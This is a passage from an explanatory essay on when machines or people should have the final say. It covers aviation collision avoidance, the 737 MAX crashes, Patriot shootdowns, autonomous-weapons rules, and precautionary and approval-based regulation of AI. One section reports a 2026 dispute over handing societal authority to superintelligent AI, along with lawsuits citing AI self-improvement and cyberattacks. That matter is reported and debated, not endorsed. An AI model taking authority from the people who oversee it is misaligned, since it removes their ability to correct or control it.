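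In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow the system's advice even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such advice, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

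The rule makes sense even if controllers have excellent judgment. The two systems coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends, which works reliably only if both crews comply. If one crew in ten ignored the advice, at least one crew would ignore it in 19% of encounters. The pilot also keeps some authority, because she normally flies the manoeuvre herself and can refuse it if it would take her into a mountain.

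### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the software that caused two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor's reading was about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered the software more than 20 times with a switch on his control column, but it could start again five seconds after he released the switch. The crew eventually lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

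This was management by exception, but each override by the pilots lasted only five seconds. The crew could have flipped two switches to disable the motor that MCAS used. Another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had done so on the same aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. But Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the crews had to work out what was happening from its effects.

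After the crash, regulators reminded pilots about the switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them in March 2019, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to correct its trim by turning a wheel by hand. The electric trim later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence, years before the crashes, that a pilot might respond too late.

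The American regulator let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if their readings differ too much. It also pushes the nose down only once each time the sensors indicate a problem, and never so far that pilots can't overcome it by pulling back on the column.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

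The software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was still waiting for the communications equipment to link it to other units. The crew's training had covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. The crew chose to fire, but they had little information apart from the classification on their screen.

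The operating mode mattered more in the F/A-18 case. Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander ordered the crew to ready their launchers. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

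The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and that crews had learned to trust the software. But this war involved nine engagements with ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The board recommended giving operators more control, along with new displays and training. Requiring an operator's consent to fire might well have saved the F/A-18's pilot, but it would have done little to protect the Tornado unless operators also had better information.

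### When the machine should prevail

Whoever has the last word needs better information than the other side, or at least different information. At Überlingen, the collision-avoidance systems were tracking each other directly, while the controller had a slower radar picture and another aircraft to deal with. On the 737 MAX, the crew had a second sensor, a second set of instruments and, in daylight, a view of the ground, none of which MCAS used. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no information that the software lacked, so their approval added little, as when an official checks Ruth's flag by rereading the wage file that produced it.

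The cases also differed in how much harm a wrong action could do. Obeying a needless collision warning usually means a short climb or descent. If ignoring a correct warning is 1,000 times as bad as obeying a false one, a pilot should obey whenever the warning has more than about a 0.1% chance of being right. A missile launch can't be taken back, and MCAS repeated its mistake until the crew could no longer correct it.

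A lack of time doesn't by itself justify giving a machine the last word. The Lion Air crew had several minutes and the Tupolev's crew about 30 seconds, but in both cases people needed to know in advance what the machine would do and whom to obey. A machine can be designed to intervene only when a person can no longer act in time. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with software that takes over just before the aircraft would hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out. It has saved more than ten pilots. It rarely interferes with pilots who are in control, and they can override it.

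### Authority over weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, though people often think it does. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to switch a weapon on.

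The directive distinguishes weapons by whether an operator selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

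Some weapons also have a standing exemption from the review, including those that an operator supervises while they defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they don't select people as targets. Patriot's automatic mode was built for attacks of this kind. The exemption is reasonable when missiles are arriving in large numbers, but the 2003 shootdowns happened when they weren't. The 2012 version had a better rule for lost contact, under which a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle was not to select new targets by itself if it was cut off from its operator.

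Governments have discussed an international rule on AI weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In October 2026 the Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. That month 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) treats as evidence of broad support for international controls.

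The treaty's members met in Geneva in November but did not agree to negotiate binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but the final text supports his account of what was removed.

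A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia thought existing humanitarian law covered these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss diplomat presiding over the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

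Russia is right that the laws of war already apply to an attack by an autonomous weapon. But they don't specify how much time or information an operator must have, and human control failed in 2003 for lack of these. The consensus rule also sets a default, because states may keep developing these weapons under existing law unless every member agrees to restrict them. A government that likes the present law therefore never has to prove that it is adequate.

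### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about a much broader transfer of authority. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report by Mills (2026), prompted the argument. According to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees had come to think that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people), and in many cases should if it can be done safely.

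Mills describes the argument that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to driving, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that driverless cars are safer.

Mills's article also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, he said that people would want to hand decisions to AI where lives and safety were at stake. The same month he said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries used them first. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

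Executives at other companies rejected any general transfer of authority. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people to keep control even as systems became more capable. He called curing cancer in exchange for losing all say over the future "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

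The day Axios published its report, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains that Amodei thought the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task. On governing, he said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

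His view of letting AI carry out tasks autonomously was mixed. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), quotes his examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thought more autonomy was "clearly desirable in many cases" and would save many lives, but he accepted that society might need to slow or stop some uses because of job losses, and to limit how far AI builds its own successors without human supervision.

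Amodei and Altman agree more than the headlines suggested. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the transfer of governance "a terrible idea", and Altman had used the same phrase about a gradual handover. Amodei complained that some rivals repeat slogans about human control while building much the same products.

Others in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, and he urges them to reject it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who saw rule by a benevolent AI as better than his greatest fear,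 that everyone might die. Predicting a handover doesn't show that people ought to consent to it.

The journalist Garrison Lovely doubts that Amodei's appeal to democracy is consistent. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), he argues that companies are racing to build machines that replace people, that nobody voted for this, and that nobody would. The last claim is hard to verify, but Lovely is pointing to a gap in the distinction between tasks and governing. Even if AI performs only tasks, somebody has to decide which ones, and so far companies have made many of those decisions themselves.

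The comparison with driverless cars is a better argument for handing tasks to machines than for letting them govern. Researchers can count crashes, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer is better. They can't count mistakes in the same way when a government decides how much to spend on pensions rather than schools, because people disagree about what would be a mistake. A better record can show that a machine is good at reaching a goal, but not who should choose the goal.

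Tasks and governing can be hard to separate in practice. Calculating Ruth's payment is a task, but deciding that a mismatch counts as a debt she must disprove is governing. Robodebt's designers made that governing decision while automating the calculation. The aviation rule adopted after Überlingen separates the two better. It gives a machine priority over a controller for one encounter, and the governments that agreed to the rule can change it.

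That power is useful only if people still understand what they have handed over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A parliament that no longer understood finance could keep the legal right to overrule an AI's budget but have no more real control over it than the official has over the 36 deductions she never reads.

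## Does the precautionary principle call for distrust of autonomous systems?

Many people who oppose giving powerful AI more authority think its developers should first have to prove that it is safe. This idea comes from environmental policy, where the precautionary principle is a family of principles holding that a lack of full proof of harm doesn't justify forgoing protection. Strong versions add that whoever proposes a risky activity must prove it safe. Applied to machines, a strong version amounts to default distrust, while weak versions require much less.

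### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not put off cost-effective measures to protect the environment merely because they lack "full scientific certainty". A government can still argue that controls on a chemical would cost too much, but not that it must wait until scientists are sure the chemical is harmful. The principle doesn't mention the burden of proof.

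In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists agreed on a stronger version of the principle at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this version, people should take precautions when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. The activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The text covers any threat of harm, not only serious or irreversible ones, and does not require precautions to be cost-effective.

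The precautionary principle also leaves the standard of proof open. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, points out that everything depends on what the proponent has to show. He quotes an extreme answer from Brent Blackwelder, president of Friends of the Earth, who told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that governments should prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". No amount of testing can show that, because under the rule of three the upper bound on a failure rate never reaches zero.

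Sunstein also describes four versions of the precautionary principle that the law professor Richard Stewart distinguished. The mildest allows regulation despite uncertainty, and the next adds a margin of safety. The third requires people to use the best available technology unless they can show that their activity poses no appreciable risk. The fourth prohibits the activity until they show this, and is the only version that amounts to default distrust.

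### From the strong version to default distrust

Suppose a hospital uses a program to calculate drug doses, and a pharmacist approves each one. The hospital now wants the program to send doses straight to the wards. An opponent could argue as follows:

1. If an activity raises a credible threat of harm, nobody should start it until its proponent has shown that it is safe enough.
2. Letting the program issue doses without approval raises a credible threat of harm.
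3. The hospital has not shown that this is safe enough.
4. The program should therefore not issue doses alone until the hospital has shown it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any disagreement must be about them. The second premise is very easy to satisfy, since even pharmacists and automatic doors raise a credible threat of harm. Whether the third is true depends on what "safe enough" means. If pharmacists make a serious mistake in one dose in 1,000, the hospital could show with 95% confidence that the program is no worse by checking 3,000 representative doses and finding no serious mistakes. The hospital could never meet Blackwelder's standard, however. The first premise is the strong precautionary principle, which most critics reject.

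If the Rio version were extended from the environment to patients, it would not support this conclusion. It would only bar the hospital from refusing a cheap safeguard, such as a maximum dose for each drug, on the ground that nobody had proved the program dangerous.

### An adviser that starts to act alone

The program does the same calculations whether or not a pharmacist approves them, so the second premise needs a reason why the program is more dangerous when it acts alone. The usual reasons are that people have fewer chances to correct a mistake, the program works faster than they can respond, it repeats its errors, and some of its actions are irreversible.

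Suppose an update makes the program misread the units for one drug, so that it calculates ten times the right dose, and the hospital issues 40 doses of that drug that night. If the program only recommends doses, a pharmacist sees each one before it goes out. Even if she misses 65% of the wrong doses, the rate at which students in Skitka's experiment followed wrong instructions, only about two get past her on average before she rejects one and can have the program switched off. If the program acts alone, it can send out all 40 before anybody looks, reaching about 20 times as many patients.

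She would stop only 35% of isolated mistakes, so weak human review is better at limiting a repeated fault than at catching single errors. This assumes that she reports the fault instead of just correcting one order, and that each wrong dose gives her a fresh chance to notice it. If the wrong figure looks normal for that drug, she may approve all 40.

How much this matters depends on the drug. Ten times the usual dose can kill if the drug is morphine but may do no harm if it is a vitamin. The hospital could also let the program reorder supplies without approval, because a pharmacist can send back a surplus. But a pharmacist's approval gives little protection if she has no time to read the orders, and waiting for it can be dangerous.

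The second premise should therefore be narrower. A system deserves default distrust if it could do serious harm before anyone had a realistic chance to stop it. That would include systems that set morphine doses but not those that place stock orders.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein thinks weak versions of the precautionary principle are sensible but says that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids both regulation and inaction. Suppose a hospital's overworked pharmacists cause 12 serious injuries a year and its dosing program would cause five. Keeping the program switched off until the hospital proves it safe would mean seven more injuries a year. If the hospital also had to prove the pharmacists safe, it couldn't issue any doses.

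He argues that people find the principle workable only because they overlook some of the risks. They care more about losses than about missed gains, react to dangers that come easily to mind, and worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones. A hospital might remember the night of the 40 overdoses for years but never count the patients its tired pharmacists harmed.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof makes it clear to firms that they must research the risks of what they sell. This is a good reason for the shift, because the maker of a dosing program can test it far more easily than a patient can. Sunstein also attacks a stricter principle than the one in the Wingspread statement. His version requires regulation even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, whereas the statement leaves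 the standard of proof open and requires an examination of the alternatives, including no action. If a hospital only has to show that the program is no worse than its pharmacists, it can compare the two and is not paralysed. The burden of proof then matters mainly when the evidence is missing or unclear, in which case the pharmacists continue to do the task.

Other defenders would apply the strong version only to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Only "catastrophic" narrows its scope much, since every death is irreversible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because scientists have not settled whether AI threatens humanity's existence, the threat could in theory require precautionary regulation. It criticizes opponents of regulation for using the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, an excuse the Rio Declaration rules out.

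Limiting the principle in this way removes most of the conflicts, because usually no more than one option risks a catastrophe. But AI may be an exception. If delaying an AI system also delayed a vaccine during a pandemic, both deploying the system and delaying it could be catastrophic. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, concludes that the principle probably gives little help with AI as a whole, because experts disagree so much about both the dangers and the benefits. That seems right, but less so for a single dosing program, because a hospital can count its mistakes.

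*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that precaution can also pass a cost-benefit test. A failure in one AI system can spread quickly if the system is connected to critical infrastructure or other safety-critical systems. A regulator who counted only the damage at the first site would underestimate the benefit of preventing the failure.

### Permission first, correction afterwards

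Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued for the opposite default in a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Under their "innovation principle", governments should encourage new technology and add safeguards where necessary, because most innovations are beneficial and pose only modest risks. They warned that precaution makes AI slower to develop, more expensive and lower in quality. They also recommended holding AI and people to the same performance standard, which would suit the hospital well.

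Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, prefers the "proactionary principle", a term he takes from the philosopher Max More. The principle protects the freedom to innovate while people plan for side effects. Thierer would treat innovations as innocent until proven guilty and deal with harm afterwards, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. He argues that people learn to make technology safer by using it and finding its faults. He adds that rules written in advance can miss harms nobody foresaw.

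His argument about learning is persuasive when people notice the harm, can trace its cause and can repair the damage, but these conditions often aren't met. Sub-postmasters could not see the faults in Horizon, and some needed more than a decade to correct the record. Regulators learned about MCAS from the first 737 MAX crash but still failed to prevent the second, and compensation can't undo the harm from Horizon or the crashes.

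Thierer accepts that some harms call for precaution. He would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life, and he puts autonomous weapons in this group. He therefore disagrees with people who would limit precaution to catastrophes mainly about who must show that a technology poses such harms. Thierer thinks the technology's critics must prove this with a proper analysis of risks and benefits.

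Requiring critics to prove a harm is too much to ask if it would be the first of its kind, because they may have no data until it happens. But if they had to show nothing, anyone could stop a technology by imagining a disaster. A burden of production is a reasonable compromise. Critics would have to give a credible account of how the harm could come about, and the developer, who has the system and its test results, would then have to answer it.

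### Kaivanto's two errors

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) argues that the two principles are compatible in their weak forms. A regulator can mistakenly stop a harmless innovation, which Kaivanto calls a type-I error, or mistakenly allow a harmful one, a type-II error. The weak forms weigh finite losses from both errors, but the strong forms in effect treat one loss as infinite, so their supporters cannot compromise.

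Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding when an imperfect signal is strong enough to act on. Suppose tests give each dosing program a danger score. Scores for harmless programs form a bell curve centred on 0, and scores for harmful ones form a curve of the same width centred on d′, where one unit is a standard deviation. A larger d′ means that the tests are better at telling the two apart. The hospital does best to block any program that scores above

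x* = d′/2 + (ln K)/d′,

where K is the expected cost of blocking divided by the expected cost of allowing:

K is one product divided by another. The first is the chance that a program is harmless multiplied by the loss from blocking a harmless program. The second is the chance that it is harmful multiplied by the loss from allowing a harmful program.

This resembles the threshold for accepting a single output, but it applies to the whole system and also depends on the quality of the tests. If the two expected losses are equal, K is 1 and the threshold lies halfway between the curves. As the harm from a bad program grows, K falls, and the hospital should block programs on weaker evidence.

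Suppose there is a 10% chance that the program is harmful. Blocking a harmless one would waste £100,000 of pharmacists' time, and allowing a harmful one would cause £9 million of damage. K is then £90,000/£900,000, or 1/10. The table gives the formula's results for weak tests (d′ = 1) and good ones (d′ = 3).

| K | Harmless programs blocked, weak tests | Harmful programs blocked, weak tests | Harmless programs blocked, good tests | Harmful programs blocked, good tests |
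|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 51% | 99.9% |
| 1/10 | 96% | 99.7% | 23% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 7% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 4% | 1% | 77% |
| 100 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% | 0.1% | 49% |

If the tests are weak and K is 1/100, the hospital should block the program without waiting for the results, because almost no score could change its decision. Kaivanto calls this a red light and identifies it with the weak precautionary principle. If K is 100, the hospital should allow the program for the same reason. This is a green light, which corresponds to the weak innovation principle. When K is between these values, the evidence can change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends an amber light, which means waiting and monitoring.

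The hospital can move towards the middle by limiting the damage a harmful program can do. If it tries the program on one of its ten wards, a harmful program might do £900,000 of damage instead of £9 million. Refusing to try a harmless program could still waste the full £100,000, because the hospital would never learn that the program was safe to use. K therefore rises from 1/10 to 1. Kaivanto explains regulatory sandboxes in this way. These are supervised trials that limit how long and how widely a firm can use a new product while the firm and the regulator learn about its risks.

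The amber light is the least developed part of the model. The formula has only two outcomes, blocking and allowing, and waiting is Kaivanto's interpretation of the middle range. This interpretation doesn't specify how long to wait or whether the program should run in the meantime. The hospital therefore still has to choose between default distrust, which keeps the program off during the wait, and default trust, which keeps it running.

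Kaivanto also acknowledges that interest groups will dispute the costs. These disputes matter most when the tests are useless or the public doesn't believe them. A small disagreement about costs then leads to opposite policies, because anyone who puts K slightly below 1 should want to block the program and anyone who puts it slightly above 1 should want to allow it. Kaivanto does not think the model can support sandboxes for general-purpose AI models, the subject of the fiercest current disputes, because people can use them in too many ways for anyone to list the possible costs.

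### Calls to stop AI until someone proves it safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists supporters as different as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

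This is close to Stewart's prohibitory version of the principle, but it also requires public consent. Even if every scientist agreed that a system was safe, it would stay banned until the public wanted it. The consent requirement addresses the objection that a good safety record doesn't entitle a machine, or its maker, to choose society's goals.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that developers could end the prohibition by meeting its conditions, but until they did, it would work as a ban. The statement also includes no measure of scientific consensus. Evidence of safety would be hard to collect, because nobody can test a superintelligent system before building one. Scientists would have to rely on mathematical arguments and on tests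 of weaker systems, which may behave differently.

The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because some of the 95% may want rapid development with more regulation and others may have no opinion.

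Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny reported on them on 13 November.

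The groups want a precautionary result, but a civil lawsuit normally puts the burden of proof on whoever brings it. Unless a statute shifts that burden to developers, the groups must show that the companies are breaking the law. They rely partly on AI systems' past cyberattacks and partly on the executives' warnings of disaster. The warnings are good evidence that the threat is credible, which would be enough to trigger the strong precautionary principle, but much weaker evidence that a particular practice is illegal. If courts treated them as proof of illegality, executives would have a reason to stop discussing the risks in public, much as the presumption about computers gave the Post Office a reason to keep quiet about Horizon's faults.

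Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, instead expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They reject the view that superintelligence will remove this limit. If they are right, society will often have time to notice mistakes, which makes it easier to defend allowing AI first and correcting it later. But they want a broad set of defences, not correction alone, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

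In Kaivanto's model, resilience reduces the damage from wrongly allowing a harmful system, so it raises K and weakens the case for a ban. For example, the hospital could keep enough pharmacists to take over from the program and stock antidotes on every ward. But slow adoption gives little protection against a fault in a system that people already use. Even if 500 hospitals had adopted the dosing program over ten years, a faulty update could reach all of them in one night.

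## Must developers prove that a system is safe, before use and after an accident?

The maker of a hospital's dosing program is better placed than the patients to produce evidence about its safety, before anyone uses it and after it hurts somebody. Laws differ widely in how much evidence they require.

| Arrangement | What the developer must show before release | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Free release | Nothing | Nobody, until something goes wrong |
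| Published safety framework | How it assesses and limits risks | The public, and the authorities if it breaks its own rules |
| Outside audit | That it follows its framework or meets some other standard | An independent auditor |
| Prior approval | That the system is safe enough | A public body that can refuse |

Under the first three arrangements, the developer may normally release the system unless somebody finds a reason to stop it, so only prior approval is a policy of default distrust.

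### The case for prior approval

American drug companies may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposes a similar agency for certain classes of algorithm, because he thinks criminal law and lawsuits will not cope with the harm complex algorithms can do. In an earlier summary, he gives self-driving cars as an example of a product whose maker might have to prove in trials that it is safe and effective before selling it. He points out that the FDA gained many of its powers only after disasters. In 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and Congress required safety evidence for new drugs the following year.

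Requiring approval also gives companies a reason to research their products. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency made companies research them. The institute adds that large technology companies can treat fines as a budget item. A $1 million fine would do little to deter a company that expects to earn $500 million from an early release, but keeping the product off the market would block those earnings.

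Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, go beyond physical safety and propose presuming that high-risk AI models are unlawful until their developers justify them, which includes showing that they are not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. This would cover the kinds of mistakes that governments make with benefits. An independent examiner who asked for evidence that Robodebt's averaging was accurate would have seen a pilot suggesting that most of its debts were probably wrong. Malgieri and Pasquale accept that their rule may not seem workable now, given how many firms use AI, and suggest starting with the largest firms' most troubling practices.

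### Cost, delay and entrenchment

Opponents reply that requiring approval also keeps good products from people who need them. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because the model could help many parts of the economy.

Delaying the dosing program for a year of review could lead to more injuries than releasing it immediately. Suppose that, if it works properly, it would prevent seven serious injuries a year at each of 500 hospitals, but that it has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, which would injure 40 patients at each hospital before anyone withdrew it. Releasing it without review would then cause 2,000 injuries on average. Waiting a year would allow about 3,150 on average, since there is a 90% chance that the program is good and would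 have prevented 3,500.

So even a perfect review would not justify a year's delay. A six-month review would be worthwhile if it caught at least 79% of such faults, and a three-month review if it caught at least 39%. If the fault could injure 400 patients at each hospital, a year's review would be worthwhile even if it caught only 16%. These figures are based on every hospital installing the program on the first day. Slower adoption would reduce both the harm from waiting and the harm from a fault.

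Approval can also protect established companies. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that large firms can pay lawyers and wait out delays, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing could become a barrier to the next generation of companies. If approval costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $2 million cannot afford to apply.

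Starting with the largest firms, as Malgieri and Pasquale suggest, would reduce this problem. But a small company's dosing program can kill a patient as easily as a large one's. For systems like that, using public money to pay for some of the testing would be better than exempting small developers.

Software raises two further difficulties. First, a pill stays the same after approval, but a developer may update a program every week. If every update needed new approval, repairs would be delayed, but if none did, patients would end up with a program that nobody had approved. The FDA partly avoids this problem by letting makers of AI medical devices get certain future changes approved in advance. Second, regulators approve a medicine for stated uses, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to test one by one. Prior approval is therefore easier to defend for a dosing program than for the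 general-purpose model it is built on.

### Presumptions in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for developers of high-risk systems, but for most high-risk uses they assess their own compliance, without approval from an outside body. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The requirements cover matters such as accuracy, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

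A provider can more easily show that its system meets the legal requirements by following a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. If the standard covers accuracy but not record-keeping, the provider still has to show that its records are adequate.

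This presumption saves companies and regulators from settling the same technical questions for every product. But it is only as good as the standard. An inspector can test a gas meter against a known volume of gas, but a standard for hiring software may mostly prescribe procedures, and a company could follow them all and still sell a program that rejects good applicants. The Act partly addresses this by letting authorities order changes to a compliant system if they find that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

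The presumption also does not extend to particular outputs, so an EU benefit agency would still have to establish that a claimant owes money. The Act might not cover Ruth's flag at all, since it is not meant to apply to programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that compares two wage figures could easily fall into that group, even though a simple rule can do as much harm as a learned one.

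A different presumption applies to general-purpose models. The Act imposes extra duties on those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

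The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It can contest the classification by arguing, with evidence, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider can ask for another assessment after six months if it has new reasons.

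Counting operations is a sensible starting point because a developer can estimate the number before anyone tests the model. But it is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The Commission can itself designate such a model or change the threshold.

The EU has since postponed the rules on high-risk systems, largely because the standards were not ready.

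| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### What American states require

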